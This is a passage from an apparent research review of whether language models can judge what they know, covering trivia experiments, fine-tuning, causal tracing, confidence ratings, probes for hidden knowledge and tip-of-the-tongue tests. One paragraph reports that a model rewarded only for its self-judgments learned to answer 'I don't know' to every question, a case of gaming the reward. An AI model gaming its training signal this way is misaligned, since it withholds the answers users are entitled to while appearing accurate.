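The first experiment used 1,460 trivia questions. The researchers put a few words or sentences before each question, some related to it and some not, and removed any text that contained the correct answer. Before a question about Elvis Presley's instrument, related words might be "Memphis" and "concert", and unrelated words might be "glacier" and "invoice".

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
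|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

The average J was 0.490 higher with related words than with unrelated ones, while accuracy was only 0.054 higher. Most of the difference in J comes from the unrelated words, which lowered it by 0.415 compared with the question alone. Related words raised it by only 0.075, so the 0.490 difference overstates how much related material inflates the judgment.

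Related words also raised accuracy by 0.070, about as much as they raised J. All three accounts can explain this result. The words may have made the question seem more familiar or led the model to retrieve more information. They may also have helped the model find the answer, and a monitor that detects the answer would then respond.

Neither cue familiarity nor accessibility easily explains the large drop after unrelated words. The question was unchanged, so its terms should have been as familiar as before. Accuracy rose slightly, so the model could still retrieve the answers despite the unrelated words.

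The words may simply have distracted the model or pushed it towards "no". *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that irrelevant text usually made models less likely to answer "yes", though the questions were about images and not the models' own knowledge. But in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same piece of reasoning higher confidence ratings, on average, when the prompt contained additional context. The adapter may instead have reacted to an unusual prompt, since Fu and colleagues describe training it on questions in a fixed format without any such text.

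The incorrect sentences are more informative about the theories because they raised J by 0.173 but lowered accuracy by 0.011. The direct-access account can't explain this, because nothing suggests that the sentences made the right answer easier to detect. Koriat's theory can explain it, because incorrect information raises the judgment as long as the person doesn't recognise it as incorrect. Cue familiarity can also explain it, because sentences about a question's subject are likely to repeat its name, much as Reder showed people some of a question's words beforehand.

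Here, incorrect sentences raised J more than correct ones (0.772 against 0.677), which neither account predicts. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of how context affects models' confidence, predicts the opposite, that correct context should raise confidence more, especially if the model can detect errors. The researchers' filter may explain the reversal. They removed any text that contained the right answer, so the correct sentences could only give background, while the incorrect ones could name a wrong answer, which would have given the model something definite to say.

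Models tend to accept suggested answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that models' total confidence across the answers offered to them was higher on trivia questions they got wrong than on those they got right. A suggested wrong answer would also have done little damage to accuracy in Fu and colleagues' experiment, because the model already missed 59% of the questions and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the score.

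### The same wrong answer again and again

On Koriat's account, a wrong answer that comes to mind easily should produce a strong feeling of knowing. To test this in a model, Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. They measured consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 12 times and gives other wrong answers 4 times, its consistency is 0.75.

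| Consistency of the wrong answers | Average J | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.413 | 840 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.486 | 178 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.571 | 71 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.591 | 29 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.808 | 31 |

J rose with consistency even though the model never produced a right answer. If J depended on whether the model could answer correctly, it should have been low throughout. The rise resembles Koriat's finding that people felt surer that they would recognise a letter string when they had written down more letters, including wrong ones.

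The relationship between consistency and J is weaker than it looks in the table. Their rank correlation is 0.24, and 73% of the questions are in the lowest group. The highest group has only 31 questions, so a few faulty answer keys could affect its result. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer nearly every time, that answer is sometimes right but missing from the key.

Familiarity could also produce this pattern, because the researchers did not compare questions about equally popular subjects. A model probably has more associations with a famous subject, and so is more likely to settle on one plausible wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this idea with results from Llama 3 8B, where wrong answers that drew on real associations with the subject made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of those about the least popular. The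 questions with consistent wrong answers may therefore have had more familiar subjects, and J may have been responding to that familiarity.

Fame influences what models report about their own knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* tested this by showing models pairs of names and asking which one they recognised better. A model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely other models knew the names. Among names the model demonstrably knew, the correlation between its ranking and its own record on them was about 0. The rankings from three companies' models agreed with one another at about 0.90. Models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, so their reports contained some accurate information. But the question was about recognising a name, and a model might use other information when asked about a particular fact.

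Training may also explain Fu and colleagues' result. Models that give the same answer every time are usually right, so an adapter trained to predict correctness can predict better by learning signs of consistency. Koriat similarly attributes people's illusions to relying on something that usually works. But in his theory, people rely on what comes to mind because they can't inspect the memory store, whereas the adapter may have learned to rely on signs of consistency because its training rewarded it.

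### Showing the model its own reasoning

In the third experiment, the model wrote solutions to 440 mathematics problems. Fu and colleagues then asked it whether it could solve each problem, showing it none, some or all of the reasoning it had written. The middle column below gives the average J for problems it solved minus the average for those it got wrong.

| Reasoning shown | Difference in average J | AUROC |
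|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The judgment became more accurate while the problem stayed the same, so familiarity can't explain the change, just as it couldn't with Koriat's letter strings. A model that has started to solve a problem has more information to base its judgment on, and this is a form of accessibility.

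However, on the simplest version of that account, more information should raise the judgment, whether the information is right or wrong. In a related test, more text moved J towards 1 on problems where the model's final judgment was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no". This is easier to explain if the model responds to how well the solution is going, which is closer to Koriat's idea of ease than to his idea of amount.

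The largest improvement came in the final quarter of the reasoning, where AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.91. By then the model had presumably reached its final answer or was close to it, so it was checking a solution instead of predicting whether it could find one. The earlier rows are more relevant to the feeling of knowing, and there AUROC rose modestly, from 0.60 to 0.67 over the first half.

### Teaching a model new facts

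If a model's judgment detects stored answers, it should reflect new answers once the model learns them. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions and tested them on other questions. They then trained the same models to judge which questions they could answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the models learned the facts, and the AUROC of J at each of the three stages.

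| Model | Accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
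| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. Two of the falls mean little, because the smallest models already had hardly any ability to judge whether they could answer. The 3B model lost almost all of this ability, and the other three falls were small.

The models' mistakes shifted in different directions. After learning the facts, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to say "no". Its illusion rate fell from 51% to 36%, and its omission rate rose from 20% to 39%. Qwen2.5-32B was more likely to say "yes" to questions it got wrong, and its illusion rate rose from 62% to 73%. If training on trivia had only made trivia questions seem more familiar, all the models should have moved towards "yes".

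These results are also weaker evidence against direct access than they appear. The models were tested on questions they had not been trained on, so their accuracy probably improved less from new facts than from learning how to answer trivia questions. A separate experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained more intensively, is a better test because it includes the questions used in training. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but the AUROC of J fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The model now judged that it could answer almost every question. Although it had stored many new answers, its judgment no longer distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

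This training may have damaged the judgment in a way unrelated to how it normally works. It also made the model forget things, and accuracy on other questions fell from 67% to 55%. AUROC on those other questions averaged 0.627 across three repeat runs, compared with 0.519 in the main run, so the damage varies a lot between runs.

The researchers also used MEMIT, which stores facts by calculating a direct change to a model's weights, to add 200 facts. Accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But 3.5% of 200 is only seven correct answers, so the first AUROC is very imprecise and the fall could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 unrelated questions, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.726 to 0.709.

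### Repairing the judgment

Training the models' judgment after teaching them new facts raised every model's AUROC above its original level, and the models kept most of their gains in accuracy. Training only the judgment changed accuracy by at most three points, except in the smallest model, which lost 14. A model's knowledge and its judgment of what it knows can therefore change separately, but these results don't show what the judgment is based on.

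The repair failed in an older family of models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. Their AUROC was 0.500 after every kind of training, even though they learned to answer more questions. A model that gives every question the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the trained models may have been repeating one reply. Fu and colleagues conclude that labels for right and wrong answers are not always enough to teach a model to judge itself.

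They also designed a gentler way to add facts. A model first writes its own answer to a question, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If it names Charlotte Brontë, the researchers replace only the name with Jane Austen and train the model on the corrected answer. They save several versions of the model as it learns and train the judgment adapter on all of them. The same question can have the label "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one.

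Because those labels change, the adapter can't succeed by memorising which questions are easy. It could still rely on familiarity, because a later version has also been trained on more of the questions.

When Qwen2.5-7B learned facts in this way, its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.603. It rose to 0.770 with the judgment adapter and to 0.809 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The illusion rate was still 43%. Much of the improvement in AUROC comes from judgment training in general, since an existing adapter called EliCal gave the original model an AUROC of 0.810 without teaching it any facts.

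The advantage of retraining became clearer when the model learned three batches of facts in turn. The AUROC of an adapter trained only after the first batch fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third batch, and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. With a new adapter after each batch, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and the illusion rate fell to 20%.

### Where in the model the judgment arises

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for the judgment. They first ran a model on a question and recorded its activations. They then corrupted the tokens that name the subject, which disrupted the judgment. Finally, they ran the corrupted question many times, each time restoring the original activation at one layer, and checked whether the original "yes" or "no" came back. If it did, the restored activation must have contained information that the judgment depends on.

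In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest recovery came about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Across six versions of the yes-or-no prompt, tested on the same 40 questions, the peak was always at layer 20 or 21 of 28. Models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters had a similar pattern. Earlier researchers who used causal tracing on factual recall found the strongest effects about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the feeling of knowing is a judgment about the model's knowledge, separate from recall itself.

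*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence ratings in two small models mainly to components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, almost all of these components were MLP sublayers between layers 24 and 35.

However, a late position in the network is weak evidence for a separate judgment. In the Qwen models, restoring the question's tokens had the most effect in the early and middle layers. The late effect appeared mainly at the prompt's closing tokens, where the model prepares its reply, and it might do so for any reply. In Geva and colleagues' account, the model extracts the answer only in the upper layers, so recall also continues past the first third of the network.

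Causal tracing can't separate the cue familiarity account from the retrieval accessibility account, because corrupting the name "Elvis Presley" both makes it unfamiliar and prevents the model from retrieving facts about him. Restoring an activation may then bring back familiarity, retrieval, or both.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the late effect appeared whether the model output "yes" or "no" and whether or not it answered correctly. This suggests that these layers produce the judgment but don't necessarily contain an accurate signal of knowledge, though the comparison used only ten examples.

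### Confidence after an answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) traced in more detail how a model rates its confidence after it has answered. This rating is not a feeling of knowing as defined here, but it could in principle be the same judgment carried forward. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, they asked whether a model works out its confidence before anyone requests it or only when asked.

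The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The activation at the line break can't reflect the request, which comes later. The researchers nevertheless found that the line break held information about the coming rating:

- Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction to the activation there raised or lowered the rating. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25. At the last token of the prompt, it was strongest at layers 30–35.
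- If they replaced the activation with one from a question that the model was unsure about, a confident rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.
- Preventing the last token from attending to the question and answer had little effect. With a short prompt, preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, against roughly 10% in a control test.

The model apparently assesses its answer just after writing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it later. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between.

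The same interventions had no effect at the token just before the answer, where any earlier feeling of knowing should have been present. The confidence rating therefore seems to be a new assessment of how well the answer fits the question, which is a reason not to use confidence after an answer in place of a judgment made before it.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the confidence rating simply reflects how easily the model retrieved its answer. A natural measure of ease is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Six measures based on these probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Either these probabilities are a poor measure of ease, or the rating depends mostly on something else.

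A model's confidence rating may also reflect whether it is ready to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, ratings in words such as "almost certain" predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.53–0.65. AUROCs for predicting the later decision were higher in every case, by 0.05 to 0.26. The probabilities of the chosen answers predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80, and had no consistent advantage in predicting the decision.

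Even a rating that measured only correctness could predict the model's decision, because the model might decide by checking whether the rating is high enough. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the answer probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. J may have the same weakness, since a "yes" to "Can you answer this question correctly?" could express readiness to answer. However, Kumaran studied only ratings given after an answer.

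### Training for self-knowledge

A model that nearly always says "yes" can seem to know itself well if its answers are usually right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a measure from psychology to deal with this problem:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it answers correctly, which is 1 minus the omission rate. The false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong, which is the illusion rate described above. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A model with hit and false alarm rates of 84% and 50% has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model that says "yes" more often, with rates of 98% and 84%. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart has a d′ of 0.

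In the two studies of Qwen2.5-7B, the wording of the prompt changed how willing the model was to say "yes" much more than it changed how well the model could distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Fu and colleagues' figures imply that it said "yes" to about 81% of trivia questions. Park and colleagues told it to say "yes" only if it was sure, and it did so for 36%. But d′, which measures how well it distinguished the questions, was similar: 0.64 in Park and colleagues' study and about 0.69 in Fu and colleagues', as calculated from their illusion and omission rates.

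Park and colleagues then trained models to improve d′. They made 32 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights and tested each copy on 256 trivia questions. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly judging whether it knew the answer. They then moved the model's weights towards those of the most successful copies and repeated the process 750 times. The point for correct answers was necessary because a model rewarded only for its judgments learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and to say, accurately, that it didn't know the answers.

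| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |

For comparison, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, though all three answered far more questions correctly than the small models did.

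The training seems to have partly taught the models to use information they already had. Before training, the 1.5B model's "yes" and "no" replies were almost uninformative, but its probability of "yes" ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Training raised this to 0.75, a much smaller improvement than you would expect from the change in d′.

The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions, and to a prompt that let the models reply "I don't know" instead of asking for a separate judgment. With that prompt, the 3B model's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

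Other kinds of training raised d′ less or even lowered it. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well it matches the overall chance of being right. Training that targeted the second cut the 1.5B model's calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised d′ only from 0.20 to 0.43. Training a base version of the model to decline questions outside its knowledge worked well by that method's own measure but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24.

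When Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the 1.5B model, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.75, about three-quarters of the full improvement. These changes were spread fairly evenly through the model. In Fu and colleagues' study, by contrast, judgment training mainly changed the late layers, so a model may be able to improve its judgment in more than one way.

Finally, Park and colleagues used questions about invented events to try to rule out cue familiarity. They trained the 1.5B model on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, and then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge whether it could answer. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its new knowledge, because it could not have known the events beforehand.

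But by the time of the test, the model had seen half of the questions many times. Its 52% accuracy is about what we would expect if it answered most of the studied questions correctly and most of the others wrongly. In that case, it could have done well by saying "yes" whenever it recognised a question, without checking whether it could retrieve the answer.

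## Can a model hold an answer it cannot produce, and does it notice?

The direct-access account claims that a model's judgment of whether it knows an answer detects stored answers. If so, the judgment should be high even when the model has stored the right answer but fails to produce it. If the judgment depends on what the model retrieves, it should be high only when the model retrieves something, whether right or wrong. To compare these predictions, researchers first have to find answers that a model has stored but doesn't give, which are "available" but not "accessible" in Tulving and Pearlstone's terms.

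### Facts that models store but don't recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by testing 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in several ways. One was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, usually about 100 words long, cut off just before the answer. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed after it. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers to either task were correct.

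The recall test left out the passage and used four questions. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, for example where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reversed it and asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four correctly more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues ran this test with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

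The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of unencoded facts fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors came from failures of recall.

The two definitions make the gap look larger, because a model can show encoding by passing one of two tests but has to pass four to show recall. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four, it would pass them all only 66% of the time. But a gap remains with an easier test. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions kept the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. The passage might also help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, though the researchers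 tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. If a model's judgments of what it knows were based on how familiar a subject is, they could therefore predict fairly well whether it would answer correctly, but they would also class many rare facts it has stored as unknown.

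In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needs several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored. An accurate feeling of knowing could help the model judge when a longer search is worthwhile.

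### Right answers that never appear

Another way to look for stored answers is to check whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Inside-Out*, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had another model grade them.

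They define a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer has the higher score / all pairs

For the capital of Australia, the right answers might be "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", and the wrong ones "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth". That gives six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If "the city of Canberra" scores lower than "Sydney" but the right answer scores higher in the other five pairs, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K is much like an AUROC calculated within a single question.

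K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, all based on the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "true" when the model is shown the answer. The internal score came from a probe on the activations for the question and answer together. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

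The probe did better in all three models, by 40% on average, with advantages ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and the researchers added the right answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training. The researchers trained it on about 2,000 marked questions of the same four kinds but did not adjust the model's own probabilities, so the probe may have learned to use information that the model itself doesn't use. A right answer can also rank first more easily if the model produced few different wrong ones.

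*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* suggests a simpler explanation for some claims of hidden knowledge. In one task, models judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the conclusions were invalid. One model answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%, although it had distinguished valid from invalid conclusions until the last step. Its final answer leaned too far towards "yes", but its knowledge wasn't deeply hidden. Such a bias can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to every answer's score would leave the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged.

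### Right answers outscored at the output

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied how a model's activations can favour the right answer when the model gives another, focusing on the first token of the answer. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and examined those where the right first token did not get the highest score.

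They first tested whether they could read the right token from the middle layers. One method, the logit lens, converts an activation from an earlier layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. The right token counted as readable if its best score in the middle layers was higher than those of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. For a question about someone's birthplace, these would be other people's birthplaces.

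This method could read the right token in 23–42% of the failures, compared with 11% for picking one of nine candidates at random. A trained probe found the right token in 27–31% of the failures, compared with 10–15% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Which failures were readable often differed by method, and only 10–16% were readable by all three methods the researchers used. "Readable" therefore means that a particular method can detect the right token, which doesn't establish that the model knows the answer.

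Whether the model produces the token depends on its score after the last layer. Each token has a fixed output vector w, and its score is the dot product of w with the model's final activation h. Ruscio and Thompson define the selection margin as the difference between the scores of the right token and its strongest rival:

M = h · w(right) − h · w(rival)

Suppose the final activation is (2, 1), the right token's vector is (3, 4) and the rival's is (6, 0). The right token scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and the rival scores 2 × 6 + 1 × 0 = 12. The margin is −2, so the model starts writing the wrong answer, even if the right token was ahead in an earlier layer.

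The researchers then increased the right token's support, which is the length of h measured along the direction of w(right). In the example, w(right) has length 5, so the support is 10/5 = 2. Raising the support to 4 changes h to (3.2, 2.6), and the right token wins by 20 to 19.2. If the support rises only to 3, the rival still wins by 15.6 to 15. The edit raises both scores because the two tokens' vectors point partly in the same direction.

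When Ruscio and Thompson raised the support to the level typical of the model's correct answers, the right token ranked first in 83–92% of the failures. A random edit of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. In five newer Qwen3 models, the success rate ranged from 47% in the smallest to 85% in the largest.

These rates are weak evidence of what the models had stored. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and a similar edit could promote the first token of a wrong answer. The edit also worked no better on readable failures (74–90%) than on failures in general. If it had released an answer that the model was about to give, it should have worked best on readable failures.

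Changing the prompt gives better evidence that some answers were available. For 18–45 questions per model, the researchers found one prompt format that elicited the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the activation entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt to the unsuccessful one. This restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activation came from a different question. The models had evidently stored these facts, but whether they could use them depended on details of the prompt, such as "Question:" versus "Q:".

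Even with the right first token, the model usually failed to complete the answer. After the edit that raised the token's support, the full answer was correct in only 31–38% of the failures. The edit affects one step, and the model generates the remaining tokens without help. If the right answer is "David Lean" and the edit produces "David", the model could still continue with "Lynch". Some of the recovered tokens began other possible answers, but Ruscio and Thompson did not establish how often the model completed one of those instead.

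### Words that a first letter brings out

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue may remember it after hearing its first letter. Xia and colleagues used this kind of hint to test whether models have stored words that they fail to name. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They left out proper names and any definitions that gave away part of the word. A model then reworded the definitions so that the test would not depend on remembering a dictionary entry exactly.

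One definition described the belief that a country should conduct its foreign affairs without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it chose the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options in every order the researchers tried. When they told it that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. It failed all 20 further attempts without the letter and all 20 with a wrong letter.

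Xia and colleagues counted a word as a failure if none of a model's 21 attempts gave an acceptable answer. This happened for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model. The models then took a multiple-choice test four times, with the options in a different order each time. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it at least three times, and as unrecognised if it chose it at most once. Among the failures, there were 11.2 recognised words for every unrecognised one in English, and 4.9 in Chinese.

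A model can pass such a test by inferring which option best fits the definition, even if it hasn't stored the link between the definition and the word. To measure this, the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that partly fitted. Models consistently chose this decoy in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was restored, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often, so inference probably explains some of the recognition but not all of it.

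The ratio of recognised to unrecognised words fell on harder tests. With more similar options, it fell to 5.7 in English and 3.2 in Chinese. When four of the models also had to define the word correctly, it fell to 3.9 and 1.7. On the strictest count, which treated any doubtful case as unrecognised, the ratio was 1.7 in English and 0.65 in Chinese.

The first-letter test avoids multiple choice. A hint may seem to help only because it gives the model another chance. For example, a word that a model produces 10% of the time will be missing from 20 attempts about 12% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore compared the hint with 20 more attempts on the same words without one. In Chinese, the hint was the word's first character. The table shows how often at least one attempt produced the right word.

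| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint helped in all six models and both languages. It also helped with words the models hadn't recognised. In English, the models produced 49% of these words after the hint, compared with 63% of the words they had recognised. Failure on the recognition test is therefore weak evidence that a word isn't available.

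If a definition fits several words, the first letter might only tell the model which one the researchers want. Three people checked the English failures, and a majority judged that the definition identified a single word in 330 cases. For these, the hint raised the success rate by 50.5 points over the second try, almost exactly as much as for the other definitions. Asking the models to reason step by step, without a hint, added 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese, compared with the same number of ordinary attempts.

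### Retrieval or constrained search

Someone who has the first letter of a crossword answer may suddenly remember the word, or may run through words beginning with that letter until one fits the clue. A model given a hint could likewise retrieve a word it had already linked to the definition, or search its vocabulary for one that fits both the definition and the hint. Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations but could not.

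They first gave the models definitions of made-up words, with the correct first letter or character as a hint. The models produced the made-up word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they weren't assembling words out of letters. This result doesn't rule out a search through real words, which would also miss a made-up word. Such a search would also explain the effect of a wrong letter, because the right word wouldn't match the hint.

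Next, the researchers gave models the first letter of a decoy, a real word that partly fitted the definition but wasn't the answer. Models produced the decoy in 14–21% of the English cases and 11–29% of the Chinese ones. Given the correct letter for the same definitions, they produced the right word in 53–73% of the English cases and 20–46% of the Chinese ones. When the researchers scored both kinds of word by the same rule, models still produced the right word more often than the decoy, by a factor of 2.0–2.9 for English definitions and 1.6–2.0 for Chinese ones. A search could also produce this difference, because the right word usually fits the definition better.

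The most informative comparison uses decoys that fit the definition about as well as the right word does. In English, models produced the right word in 61.8% of these cases and the decoy in 32.9%. A search that considers only the definition and the letter can't easily explain this difference. However, the comparison uses only 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8 to 48 percentage points. The right word may also have appeared more often with similar descriptions in the training text. In Chinese, the figures were almost equal, at 32.0% and 30.8%.

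A search should also become easier when few words begin with the letter. The hint brought out 65% of English words with the least common first letters and 56% of those with the most common ones. This small difference is consistent with a search, but it could easily be due to chance. Xia and colleagues say that separating retrieval from search would require reading the word from the model's activations before it sees the hint. Ruscio and Thompson's methods do something similar for factual answers, but to work here they would need to detect more than which word best fits the definition.

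This uncertainty matters less for the feeling of knowing, because on either explanation the model has stored the word and can produce it with a small hint. But only on the retrieval explanation is there a specific link between the definition and the word before the hint, which the model could detect when judging whether it knows the word.

The hint did not help with other kinds of facts. Xia and colleagues gave four models 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and the products of two-digit numbers. Of the answers that the models failed to produce but then recognised, they produced 2.0% when given a correct first character and 1.3% when given a wrong one. The researchers suggest that the hint fails for answers that a model can derive from the question. This explanation fits multiplication, which a model can calculate, but not capitals or elements, which it has to remember.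 The strong effect of the first letter may therefore be specific to finding words from definitions, and it can't be assumed for the trivia questions that most studies of models' self-knowledge use.

### Tip-of-the-tongue reports

Even if a model has stored a word, it may not report that it has. Xia and colleagues asked models to name a word, reply "TOT" ("tip of the tongue") if they felt they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or reply "DK" if they didn't know it. They then compared the reports for words the models recognised with those for words they didn't.

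The comparison uses an odds ratio. Suppose a model fails to name 120 words, of which it recognises 100. If it reports "TOT" for 60 of the recognised words, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If it reports "TOT" for 10 of the 20 unrecognised words, the odds are 10 to 10, or 1. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the reports don't distinguish the two groups.

When Xia and colleagues asked for the report in a new conversation, the odds ratio was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74–1.09). But a model may retrieve a different word in a new conversation. When asked for the first letter of a word they could name correctly, models often gave the first letter of a different word. One model that could name "adventure" still answered "E", apparently because the definition had cued "escapade".

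To prevent this, the researchers also asked for the report just after telling the model its answer was wrong. The odds ratio was then 1.06, with an interval of 0.75–1.50. The reports therefore did not detectably differ between recognised and unrecognised failures, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest difference.

How often a model reported "TOT" depended mostly on the model and on when the researchers asked. Out of 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B reported "TOT" for 4 and Mistral 7B for 1,468. Llama 3.1 70B reported it for 10 words when asked in a new conversation, but for 78% of the words it recognised but had failed to produce when asked after its answer was rejected. The models' success at recognising words varied much less, so these differences probably reflect response habits learned in training.

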